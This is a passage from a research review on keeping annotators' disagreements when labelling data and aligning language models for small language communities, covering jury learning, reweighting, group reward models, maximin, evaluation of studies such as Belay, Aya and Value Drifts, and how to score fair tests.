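2. A model learns to predict each annotator's label from the text, the person's own past labels and the groups they belong to.
3. A developer specifies a jury, for example six townspeople and six villagers.
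4. For each new post, the system randomly picks annotators to fill those seats, predicts their votes and takes the majority.
5. It repeats this with many juries drawn to the same specification, and reports the typical verdict and how often the juries reached it.

A group can therefore hold more jury seats than its share of annotators would give it, and the allocation can vary by topic. In one scenario in *Jury Learning*, an online community reserves four of the 12 seats for the group a news story is about, such as women for stories about women's rights.

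The system fills each jury seat with a prediction of how a particular person would vote, and that person may differ from others in their group. This helps because demographic details alone are weak predictors of how someone will judge a text. But if the predictions for a whole group are poor, drawing more juries won't correct them, because every jury uses the same predictions.

A jury of six townspeople and six villagers needs at least six annotators from each group, and the system rejects a jury if either group has too few. The example has only two villagers, so the largest balanced jury has four members and would split two-two over every joke about accents. A three-member jury would always find the jokes offensive if villagers held two of the seats and fine if townspeople did, so in a case like this whoever assigns the seats effectively decides the verdict.

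Jury learning at least forces that person to write the decision down, so that others can challenge it. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test jury learning, partly because HateXplain has no information about annotators' backgrounds. A project with ten annotators could fill a small jury from two broad groups, but the random draws would keep choosing the same few people, and with only three annotators a random draw would be pointless.

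### Reweighting to match the community

Reweighting corrects for groups that have too few annotators. Suppose villagers make up 60 per cent of the community in the example. On each post, the project gives the villagers' labels a total weight of 0.6 and the townspeople's 0.4. The labels for posts 1 to 4, which are similar, all become 60 per cent offensive, matching the community's make-up. Before reweighting, their soft labels ranged from 33 to 67 per cent, depending on who had labelled each post.

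*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier studies suggesting that extra weight for under-represented groups can correct a model's bias against them. The weights can be applied to soft labels, to the outputs for individual annotators or to a simple vote. With a vote, however, the label on all four posts becomes "offensive" and the townspeople's view is lost instead, because reweighting changes which group is in the majority without protecting the group left in the minority.

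D alone now carries 60 per cent of the weight on post 1, so the townspeople can't outvote her if she misread the post. Weighting also can't help a group that has no annotators.

To reweight judgements by group, a project needs to know each annotator's group and that group's share of the community. A census may supply the shares for Hindi or Hausa, but a small language may have no reliable count of speakers by village, age or clan. Ten annotators could support weights for two or at most three groups. With three annotators, reweighting mostly means choosing which person's opinion counts more.

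### Separate reward models for different groups

With preference data, a project can similarly fit one reward model per group instead of a single model to everyone's comparisons. It can define the groups by what people say about themselves or by clustering their choices. Each model then gives its own scores to the same candidate answers.

Suppose a community is 70 per cent religious and 30 per cent secular, and a third candidate answer asks the bereaved user what they would find comforting. The two reward models might produce these scores:

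| Answer | Religious group | Secular group | Average weighted by group size | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers religious comfort | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.10 | 0.0 |
| Offers secular comfort | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Asks what would help | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

If a user's group is known, the model can follow that group's scores. This serves both groups, but users have to state their religion or the model has to infer it, and a wrong inference could offend a grieving person. This method also treats members of a group as alike, although some religious people would prefer practical help.

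If one answer has to serve everyone, the developers need a rule for combining the scores. An average weighted by group size narrowly favours the religious answer, even though the secular group likes it least. The usual alternative is maximin, which picks the answer with the highest minimum score across the groups. Here it selects the question, which is neither group's favourite but suits both fairly well.

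Maximin can only choose from the answers available. If the model that wrote the candidates had not produced the question as one of them, maximin would choose the secular answer, because a lowest score of 0.5 is higher than one of 0.0. That half-point difference would be enough for 30 per cent of the community to get their favourite answer while the other 70 per cent got the one they like least.

The scores must also be on a common scale, which preference data alone does not supply. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences between scores matter. Adding 3 to the secular group's scores would leave every predicted choice in that group unchanged, but the lowest score any group gives each option would become 3.0 for the religious answer, 0.5 for the secular one and 2.0 for the question. The religious answer would then win under maximin. Developers can set each group's average score to zero,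 or measure how much each answer improves on the model's current one. Both conventions are reasonable but may favour different answers, so a project should publish the one it used.

Developers can also protect the worst-off group when fitting a single reward model. At each stage of training, they check which group's choices the model predicts least accurately and give that group's comparisons more weight. This prevents a large group from dominating just because it supplied more data. But if two groups want opposite things, a single set of scores can't satisfy both, and the model is likely to give the competing answers nearly equal scores.

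Ten annotators could be split into two groups of five, so each reward model would represent five people. With three annotators, a "group" may be one person. Maximin, which protects the worst-off group, would then give that person something close to a veto over every answer, even when they had misunderstood the task. Its fairness also depends on which groups are listed, so whoever draws up the list decides which minorities it protects.

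### What a small project can use

The table assumes that the project knows who gave each label, except for soft labels, which need only the counts.

| Method | Additional data needed | With three annotators | With ten annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several labels per item | Usable, but the shares are coarse | Usable |
| One output per annotator | At least 50 labels per person, preferably hundreds | Usable | Usable |
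| Clustering by agreement | More annotators than labels per item, with items in common | Not usable | Possible if the project plans the overlap |
| Jury learning | Annotators' characteristics, and enough people to fill each group's seats | Not usable | Only for small juries from two broad groups |
| Reweighting | Each annotator's group, and the groups' shares of the community | Rarely sensible | Possible for two or three groups |
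| Group reward models | Many comparisons from several people in each group | Only as models of individuals | Possible for two groups |
| Maximin | Group reward models and a common scale | Not advisable | Only with great care |

A project with three annotators should keep their labels separate and use soft labels or one model output per person. It can also get more information from each annotator by letting them choose more than one label, reject all the labels on offer and say how confident they are, as Basile and colleagues recommend. An annotator might mark a joke as fine between friends but offensive from a stranger, a distinction that a vote between "fine" and "offensive" would lose.

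Projects with about ten annotators have a harder choice, because they can have everyone label every item or split the work to cover more items. It is probably best to have all ten label a few hundred contested items and two or three label each of the rest. The shared items would give the project comparable data on every annotator and every pair of annotators. The project could then try several of these methods on the same labels before choosing one.

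## How well perspectivist methods work

Perspectivist methods made some impressive gains in their largest test on low-resource languages. Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, in which several people had labelled short texts for hate speech, sentiment or emotion. For each dataset, they trained one model on the majority labels and others on individual annotators' judgements, and they clustered the annotators where they could. The table gives average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts every label equally, however rare.

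| Task | Majority labels | Separate models, combined by a vote | One output layer for all annotators or clusters (multi-label) | One output layer each (multitask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 49.2 |

The best method for each task gained 12.7 points on hate speech, 12.4 on sentiment and 4.1 on emotion.

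The averages cover 39 datasets because the results omit Swahili emotion. In 24 of the 39, the same few people labelled everything, so clustering did not apply. Those datasets test only whether it helps to model each annotator separately. Across the other 15, multitask models averaged 64.1 with clusters and 57.2 with one output per person, compared with 52.7 for majority labels. Clustering beat individual outputs in 11 of the 15.

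Belay and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to uneven contributions, as in the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, where one of 11 annotators labelled 46.3 per cent of the items. Each item has three labels, so this annotator supplied about 15 per cent of all the labels, compared with an equal share of 9 per cent. The effective number of contributors must therefore be above six. The least active annotator is a bigger problem, having supplied only 676 labels.

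### Baselines that failed to train

Belay and colleagues give two different majority-label scores for Yorùbá sentiment, 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another. The overall average of 42.7 uses the lower score. With the higher score, the average would be 45.2, and the gain on sentiment would shrink from 12.4 points to 9.9.

The lower score is suspicious for another reason. About 49 per cent of the Yorùbá texts are neutral. A model that called every text neutral would get an F1 score of 65.8 for that label and zero for the other two, which averages 21.9. Several other majority-label scores are also close to what a model would get by always giving the most common label:

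| Dataset | Score with majority labels | Score for always giving the most common label | Score with the best method for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá sentiment | 21.9 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| Mozambican Portuguese sentiment | 26.5 | 26.5 | 66.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin sentiment | 23.5 | 23.7 | 71.8 |
| Kinyarwanda sentiment | 19.2 | 19.0 | 64.7 |
| Zulu hate speech | 21.0 | 22.8 | 89.7 |
| English hate speech | 47.4 | 47.5 | 73.6 |

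These models had probably learned to give nearly every text the same label. The Zulu result is especially hard to explain as a loss of perspectives, because all three annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the tweets. The failure also occurred without majority labels. The multitask model for Amharic sentiment scored 26.7, the score it would get by calling everything negative.

Without the four sentiment datasets in the table, the multi-label method averages 48.3, compared with 52.6 for majority labels. The whole gain on sentiment therefore comes from languages where the majority-label model seems to have failed. The hate speech result is more robust. Without Zulu and English, the multitask method still raises the average from 66.1 to 72.5. It beat majority labels in 12 of the 13 languages on hate speech and in 12 of 14 on emotion. Separate judgements probably help a model learn these tasks,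 but by a few points rather than 12.

Belay and colleagues combined each model's outputs by majority vote and compared the result with the annotators' majority label, so a model that ignored every dissenting annotator could score 100. Even a real gain here would therefore not show that the models preserved minority views. Belay and colleagues suggest using soft labels as the standard in future work.

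### Results on contested items

*What Majority Labels Hide*, the study of sexism in three Arabic dialects, provides a more controlled comparison. Bazaid and Zubiaga used its 6,731 comments to train two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels and with one output per annotator. They kept everything else as similar as possible, and no baseline collapsed.

The three kinds of training gave almost identical macro-F1 scores, between 75.1 and 75.5 on average. None of the 16 comparisons with majority labels showed a clear difference. Perspectivist training brought the models' predictions slightly closer to the split among annotators. The predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by an average of 25 percentage points after training on majority labels, 24 with soft labels and just under 24 with individual outputs.

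The average combines opposite effects on contested and unanimous comments. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. This happened because the models had become less certain in general, even about comments on which the annotators agreed.

The models were poor at recognising which comments people disagree about. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model was less certain about the contested one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 59 per cent for a simple model based on word frequencies on the same test set. A common proposal is to let the model handle clear cases and send contested ones to people, which requires it to tell the two apart.

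Muhumuza and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with the English posts in HateXplain. They describe three interventions that all failed to recover minority judgements. One is training on majority labels, the practice they criticise, so the study tests only two remedies.

| Result on the test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
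| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Predictions on disputed posts that matched a minority label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts disputed between hateful and offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Neither remedy improved accuracy on disputed posts, and individual outputs reduced it from 45.4 to 24.5 per cent on those whose majority label was "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can repair the damage, and that projects have to change how they collect labels. They suggest replacing the distinction between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm.

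The results don't fully support that conclusion. Accuracy here means matching the majority label, so it doesn't reward a model for learning the minority's view. The third row isn't much better as a measure. When annotators split two to one, guessing at random among the three labels would match the minority a third of the time, so a rate of 30 per cent doesn't show that a model has learned anything about the minority. A model could also raise this rate by making more mistakes.

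The researchers also averaged the individual outputs for each post, most of which belonged to annotators who had never seen that post. They did not check whether each output predicted its own annotator's labels, so the study does not show whether the outputs had learned minority views before the averaging.

The drop in confidence is a benefit, because a wrong answer does less harm if the system signals doubt. Some of the drop is automatic, though, since averaging different predictions produces a less certain one.

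### Predicting individual annotators

Perspectivist methods look better when researchers score them against individual annotators' labels. In the moral-values study by Ren and colleagues, modelling each annotator improved predictions of individual labels most for purity (from 56.3 to 72.9) and authority (from 57.3 to 71.3), and least for fairness (from 69.7 to 74.9). This is encouraging for community projects, where modesty and deference are likely to be disputed, although the study used English tweets.

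Ren and colleagues also averaged the model's outputs for all 23 annotators to produce one label per tweet. The version that best predicted individuals was substantially worse at matching the aggregated labels than a model trained on them. They attribute this partly to gaps in the data, because the average included predictions for annotators who had never labelled tweets on that topic. A reader who saw only the aggregated score would have concluded that modelling individuals had failed.

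Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results from 15 teams on four datasets in a competition on learning from disagreement. Teams were scored on how well they predicted both the split among annotators and each annotator's labels. In the most relevant dataset, 506 annotators judged whether social media replies in nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi, were ironic. Always predicting the most common label gave an error rate of 31.6 per cent for individual judgements. The winning system reduced this to 28.9 per cent and was the only one to do significantly better than the baseline.

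More teams beat the baseline when they had to predict only the split among annotators. One of the two teams that tied for first place on irony used no information about individual annotators. It trained several models on varied versions of the data and averaged them. A project that only needs to measure how divided people are may therefore not need to model each person.

Results were much better on two small English datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything, a setup that resembles many community projects. In judging whether one sentence followed from another, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5 to 12.4 per cent. However, the top systems also used explanations that the annotators had written for their labels. If these included explanations for the test items, they would have revealed much of the answer.

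The two top-ranked systems gave a language model examples of how an annotator had labelled earlier items. The examples helped the winning system a great deal, but demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well any system would predict a new annotator's labels.

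Some annotators are also harder to predict than others. Lowmanstone and colleagues ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and compared prediction errors across annotators within each dataset. Squared error rose by 2.5 per cent of the squared width of the rating scale for each standard deviation increase in how often an annotator disagreed with other people who rated the same texts. If the typical error were 24 points on a 100-point scale, it would be about 29 points for an annotator whose rate of disagreement was one standard deviation higher.

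How much an annotator had labelled made no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring for volunteers who can give only a few hours, but the study did not test the effect of removing labels from anyone's training data. It is also unclear from the study whether the unusual annotators held rare opinions or gave erratic answers. Erratic answers are hard for any method to predict, and having annotators label some items twice would show how common they were.

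Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who want high model performance should improve their guidelines to increase annotator agreement. This makes sense for tasks with a right answer, but in a project studying norms it could raise performance by removing the differences the project set out to record.

### Steering with 50 examples

All these studies train classifiers, which need thousands of labels. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, tried to adapt a language model with only 50 samples. "Low-resource" in their title refers to the small number of annotations, not to the language used.

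Their method, called steering, changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They ran the model on each sample with and without feedback expressing a particular perspective. They measured the difference using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activity into a long list of mostly inactive features. They then averaged this difference over the samples and added the average to the model's activity on new questions.

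| Task and model | No feedback | Three examples in the prompt | Steering with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions, Llama (distance from people's answers, lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Survey questions, Gemma (distance, lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Hate speech, Llama (F1, higher is better) | 15.3 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| Hate speech, Gemma (F1) | 36.8 | 46.3 | 21.4 |
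| Misinformation, Llama (F1) | 16.1 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Misinformation, Gemma (F1) | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.8 |

Luo and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but steering made Gemma much worse at detecting hate speech. On that task, including three examples in the prompt worked better than steering for both models. The feedback for the survey questions was synthetic, and the hate speech feedback consisted of general definitions. Only the misinformation task used comments from individual annotators.

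A community project would also need a model for which someone has already built a sparse autoencoder, since building one can cost more than ordinary training. Steering produced more nonsensical text, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that it improved the model's understanding of the task, so it is unlikely to supply knowledge of Hula or Igala customs that the model lacks. For now, a small project would do better to put a few labelled examples in the prompt and test whether they help.

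### Objections and replies

Critics of perspectivism object that it preserves errors. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10 per cent of clear items, a majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent of them, while soft labels will put an average of 10 per cent of their weight on the wrong answer. The objection is correct for spelling, grammar and plain facts, where projects should use majority votes.

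When annotators disagree about norms, a majority vote removes the minority's judgements along with the mistakes. Projects can check for mistakes directly, as the Arabic sexism study did. Its annotators averaged 98.3 per cent correct on 450 control items with clear answers. When they saw 96 earlier comments again, they gave the same label 93.4 per cent of the time. Carelessness therefore can't plausibly explain the wide gap among the Moroccan annotators, although the control items don't test how consistently someone judges borderline cases.

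A more serious worry is that keeping every judgement protects harmful views. Some annotators will see nothing wrong with abuse of a minority, and a system that adapts to each user's group could repeat those views to people who share them. Majority voting also protects harmful views when most annotators hold them. Muhumuza and colleagues cite research in which modelling the ratings of a targeted group recovered information that the majority vote had discarded. In such cases, perspectivist methods can protect the people under attack.

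It can also be hard to agree on which view is harmful. In the Arabic study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 89 comments as sexist that the annotators' majority and both trained models had labeled acceptable. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslims. All three annotators had marked 23 of the 35 as not sexist. Readers will disagree about whether the flags impose a foreign standard on religious advice or whether the young local annotators, two-thirds of them men, failed to notice pressure on women. Keeping each annotator's label can't settle this dispute, even when the labels are unanimous.

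The best safeguard is to keep recording a view separate from acting on it. A project can keep all the judgements, set a few firm limits on what the finished system may do, such as a ban on encouraging violence, and publish who chose those limits. Xu and Jurgens note that most evaluations in this field report differences between groups without stating what result would be fair. They also warn that a model with little data on a group may fill the gap with stereotypes, so members of a small minority need to check the predictions made for their group.

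Modeling annotators separately takes fewer computing resources than it might seem. Belay and colleagues' model for African languages takes up 2.24 gigabytes, so 11 separate copies would need about 25 gigabytes. They estimate that training a separate model for each of the 11 Nigerian Pidgin annotators would take 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Shared models with several outputs need fewer resources. If a project has already collected separate labels, keeping them takes almost no extra storage.

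The main expense is collecting several judgements per item. The Arabic study used three annotators for each of its 7,651 items, which meant nearly 23,000 judgements, enough to label three times as many items once each. Labelling more items would probably be a better use of the money for spelling corrections, but with only one label per item, a project studying norms couldn't detect any disagreement. The work is also hard on members of a targeted group who have to read abuse aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues call for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

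Finally, a deployed system often has to give one answer. A filter must either remove a post or leave it up. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that many applications need a single label and that their method has no good way to produce one. With perspectivist methods, developers still have to choose, but they can do so later and more openly. The same set of labels can support a strict filter for a children's site and a looser one for a political forum, and people can object to either filter's rule without anyone having to collect the data again.

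Chatbots have more options than filters do. A chatbot can ask a bereaved user what would help, or explain that families differ. In other cases it will still need a default.

### How to score a fair test

To compare the methods fairly, researchers would train the same base model on the same items with majority labels, with soft labels, with one output per annotator and, if there are enough annotators, with clusters of them. The items should originate in the language itself. Researchers should run each method several times and include a baseline that always predicts the most common label, so that readers can spot a model that failed to train.

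The choice of score matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose one annotator labels 100 posts and disagrees with the majority on 20 of them. One model simply predicts the majority label for her every time. Another correctly predicts 12 of her 20 disagreements, but wrongly predicts that she will disagree on eight other posts. With two possible labels, they score as follows:

| | Model that copies the majority | Model that has partly learned her view |
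|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | 100% | 80% |
| Matches her own label | 80% | 84% |
| Predicts her disagreements | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The first model scores much higher against majority labels, although it has learned nothing about her. The order reverses when the models are scored against her own labels, but a reader could easily miss the four-point difference. Only the last row makes the contrast obvious, and it is meaningful only alongside the eight false predictions, because a model could catch every disagreement by always predicting disagreement.

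A project should publish at least these results for each method:

- how often it predicts each annotator's own label, compared with always giving that person's most common label;
- how often it predicts disagreements with the majority, and how often it invents them;
- how far its predicted split is from the annotators' actual split, with contested and unanimous items reported separately;
- the results for the annotators it predicts worst, as well as the average;
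- how often annotators repeat their own labels after a few weeks, since nobody can expect a model to predict a person much better than she predicts herself.

The test also needs enough contested items. In the Arabic data, annotators split on about a third of the comments, and each split has one dissenter, so a test set of 450 comments would contain only about 50 dissenting labels per annotator. If a model correctly predicted 60 per cent of those, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Adding more contested items would narrow it, but the project would need to report them separately so that readers don't think the community is more divided than it is.

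A community needs more than accurate predictions of its contributors' judgements. A project with enough speakers should also keep some annotators entirely out of the training data and test whether the predicted splits match their judgements, which is impossible with only three annotators. If a method works well for its own ten annotators but poorly for ten new ones, it has learned the habits of the people who took part.

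The same scoring would work for preference data. Annotators would compare fixed pairs of candidate answers, and each method would predict which answer each annotator chose. None of the studies described here has done this in a low-resource language, so the evidence for perspectivist reward models comes from classifiers.

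## Checking whose norms the trained model took up

Skewed data doesn't always produce a skewed model. Even if most of a project's annotators prefer religious comfort for a bereaved user, the finished model may offer secular comfort, because other training data pulled it the other way. At least five influences compete:

- text from the first stage of training, which gives the model its habits before alignment starts;
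- English instruction and preference data, whose effects can carry over to other languages;
- machine translations of English data;
- rules that the developer writes for the model's behaviour;
- the community's own data.

A developer can easily work out how much of the training data came from a community. Measuring how much that data changed the model's answers is harder, and few researchers have tried.

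### The volunteers' share of the Aya model

Cohere For AI used the Aya volunteers' examples to train its own model. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) started from mT5, an older 13-billion-parameter model first trained on a trillion tokens of web text in 101 languages. They then assembled 203 million prompts and answers, of which about 199,500, or one in a thousand, came from the volunteers.

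The researchers raised that proportion by giving each source a sampling weight, which is the share of training examples drawn from it.

| Source | Examples available | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|
| Aya volunteers | 199,500 | 10% |
| Machine translations of English datasets | 7.5 million | 47.5% |
| Machine translations of answers by Command, Cohere's commercial model | 6.8 million | 22.5% |
| Existing datasets, mostly reformatted as prompts and answers | 188.6 million | 20% |

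Translations had seven times the weight of the volunteers' examples. Training drew 25 million examples, counting repeats, so each volunteer example was used about 12.5 times on average.

The 10 per cent is an average, and the share must have varied widely by language. If the translations were spread evenly over their 93 languages, each language had about 188,000 translated examples during training. Malagasy's 14,597 volunteer examples would have accounted for about 183,000 training examples, nearly as many as the translated ones. A language with 500 volunteer examples would have had about 6,300 in training, or 3 per cent of its combined total.

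The researchers also tried a weight of 25 per cent for the volunteers' data, so each example appeared more than 30 times. They report this version usually had the lowest average scores, and suspect it fitted a small dataset too closely. But in the published scores, it matched the final model on language-understanding tasks absent from its training (73.9 per cent for both) and did as well at summarising and answering questions. It was clearly worse at translating into English, with 25.1 points against 29.1. A developer could probably give a community's data more weight without losing much performance.

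None of these tests measured values. The researchers trained one version without the volunteers' data and found that adding the data improved the model's open-ended answers. But GPT-4 judged which answers were better overall, not which norms they reflected. Asking both versions about funerals or marriage would have been a good test of whether the model had taken up the volunteers' norms.

A small share of the data can have a large effect if little else in the mixture covers the same subject. According to human judges, the Aya model complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests in Arabic, English and Hindi. The researchers then trained a safer version by adding example refusals with a sampling weight of 3 per cent, and the rate fell to between 4 and 11 per cent. Community data on mourning customs might have a similar effect if the translated data barely mentions mourning.

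Those refusals also introduced a rule that the developers had written. To generate them, the researchers told an early Aya model to turn down anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, offensive or illegal", and machine-translated this instruction into each language. People differ over what is offensive, but the instruction left the model to decide. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Constitutional AI on similar grounds, because its developers fix a list of principles in advance and so bypass disagreement about them.

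A model can also pick up behavior from other models. Before safety training, Aya's refusals often included a statement, in the user's language, that Cohere had trained it. Üstün and colleagues therefore assume that Aya learned to refuse from translated answers by Cohere's Command model.

### Dialects, languages and opinions after alignment

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. The models are from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the study is still useful because it tested language skills and opinions separately.

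One test gave models transcripts of American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English playing a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word. The models had to guess the word. Before alignment, they were right 5 to 8 per cent of the time, whatever the dialect. Training one Mistral model on instruction data raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

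Alignment also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had aimed mainly at English. The English data may not account for all of this improvement, because about 13 per cent of the instruction data for Tülu, one of the models, was in other languages, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and Tülu got worse at answering questions in Bengali. These results concern skill and don't show whether English speakers' norms carry over too.

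For opinions, Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The Llama model's agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 points higher than its agreement with Americans before alignment and 3.5 points lower afterwards. All the models switched in the same direction, and they also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian and Chinese opinion. GPT-4 supplied the preference data for three of the four finished chat models, so a skewed group of human annotators at that stage can't explain the shift in those three.

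The study also found a strong bias in a reward model, but the chat model trained with it did not pick up that bias. The researchers gave the Starling reward model 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 poll. The chat model ranked countries much as its untuned base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference training did not cover questions of this kind, so the reward model's scores on them had no effect.

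The same could happen to a community's norms. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses that show deference to elders, but none of the training prompts involve elders, the finished model may keep whatever norms about elders it learned from the web. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers compared released models and could not change one part of the training at a time.

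### When a model's values change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models themselves. At regular points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

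The biggest changes came early, during training on instruction data, and depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on the WildChat dataset raised a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. Training on the Alpaca dataset barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. WildChat consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so the model probably learned to do the same.

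Preference training usually changed the models' stances less, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets were too alike. When the researchers made pairs with clearly different stances, preference training did shift the models, though the results varied by training method even with the same pairs. Some of the changes the researchers call minimal look substantial. With a standard dataset, one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

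The experiments used English, but they suggest that a community project shouldn't rely on preference data alone. A few hundred written answers to bereaved users may change a model's norms more than thousands of choices between answers that all offer the same kind of comfort.

### Training the same model on different groups' feedback

Ali and colleagues tested more directly whether a group's judgements affect the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring them from one to five for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to reply as, for example, a believer in patriarchy. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85 per cent of the time.

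Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. The paper describes this as men rating answers 18 per cent less toxic, but the figure is a difference in odds, not in ratings. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 per cent higher than white participants'. There was also much disagreement within the groups compared, where agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa.

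The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's, relative to men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals', relative to conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants', relative to Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

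These differences are 3 to 5 percentage points, and all are statistically significant. They appeared only in the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. This table shows how much each method changed toxicity compared with the untrained models.

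| What the models learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers that everyone had rated the same | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, over twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. Some of the advantage may come from having more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers, and people agreed fully on roughly 260 of those. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging worked much better than taking the first person's rating, and both leave one rating per answer.

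Lower toxicity does not show that a model has kept minority views. GPT-4o-mini also judged every model by the same standard, although the groups had different standards. Black participants, for example, might have seen more emotional awareness in the model trained on their ratings than GPT-4o-mini did. The experiment shows that feedback from different groups produces measurably different models, but not that each group would prefer the model trained on its own feedback.

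A limited search turned up no experiment of this kind in a low-resource language. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts reward models to the preferences of particular countries, but it uses English data. It warns against assuming that the method would work for preferences in people's own languages, such as Spanish in Chile or Hebrew in Israel. Its tests count a preference as country-specific if it disagrees with a global reward model, which the paper calls a measurement convenience that should not be mistaken for a country's authentic values.

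### What a values survey can miss

Comparing a finished model with a values survey is cheaper than training several versions of the model. However, surveys rarely cover individual language communities, and even countries can be hard to compare. Of the 2,556 questions in their survey collection, Ryan and colleagues could use only the 245 that had answers from all seven countries.

A model can match a community's survey answers exactly and still often give individuals something they don't want. Suppose 70 per cent of a community want religious comfort, and a model offers it to a random 70 per cent of bereaved users. This matches the survey, but only 58 per cent of users would get the kind of comfort they want (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always offering religious comfort would suit 70 per cent of them, and asking first might suit nearly everyone, but both would match the survey less well.

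A model's answers to survey questions may also be a poor guide to what it writes elsewhere. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that deployment context changes the preferences and values a model expresses.

*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to test models against individuals' preferences instead of national averages. It starts with the PRISM dataset, which covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. GPT-4o used each person's record to write three questions, each with one answer that fit the person's preferences and one that went against them. The model being tested receives a question and the person's profile, including age, education and country of birth. A second model judges whether the reply fits that person's preferences.

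The test sorts preferences into seven qualities, such as creativity, fluency and factuality. These are rather different from norms, since a person who cares about factuality could hold any view on marriage. The test also gives the model a profile that most real users never supply, so it shows how well the model adapts to a description but little about its default answers.

Some of the results are hard to believe. GPT-4o's replies suited people from Turkey 97.2 per cent of the time and people from Brazil 5.6 per cent. DeepSeek-v3 scored 100 per cent for Indonesia and zero for Brazil. With an average of 20 people per country, a few unusual people could change a country's score a lot, and Liang and colleagues say the figures don't represent nations. But a capable model's replies are unlikely to have suited almost none of the Brazilians, so the questions or the judging may be faulty.

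Training on this data raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy at favouring the suitable answer from 44.1 to 99.6 per cent on held-back items from the same set. On a different preference test, its accuracy rose only from 50.5 to 54.9 per cent. GPT-4o wrote both the suitable and unsuitable answers, and their style probably made them easy to tell apart. A project that uses a model to write its own test could score just as high without having taught anyone's norms.

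### A check that a project can run

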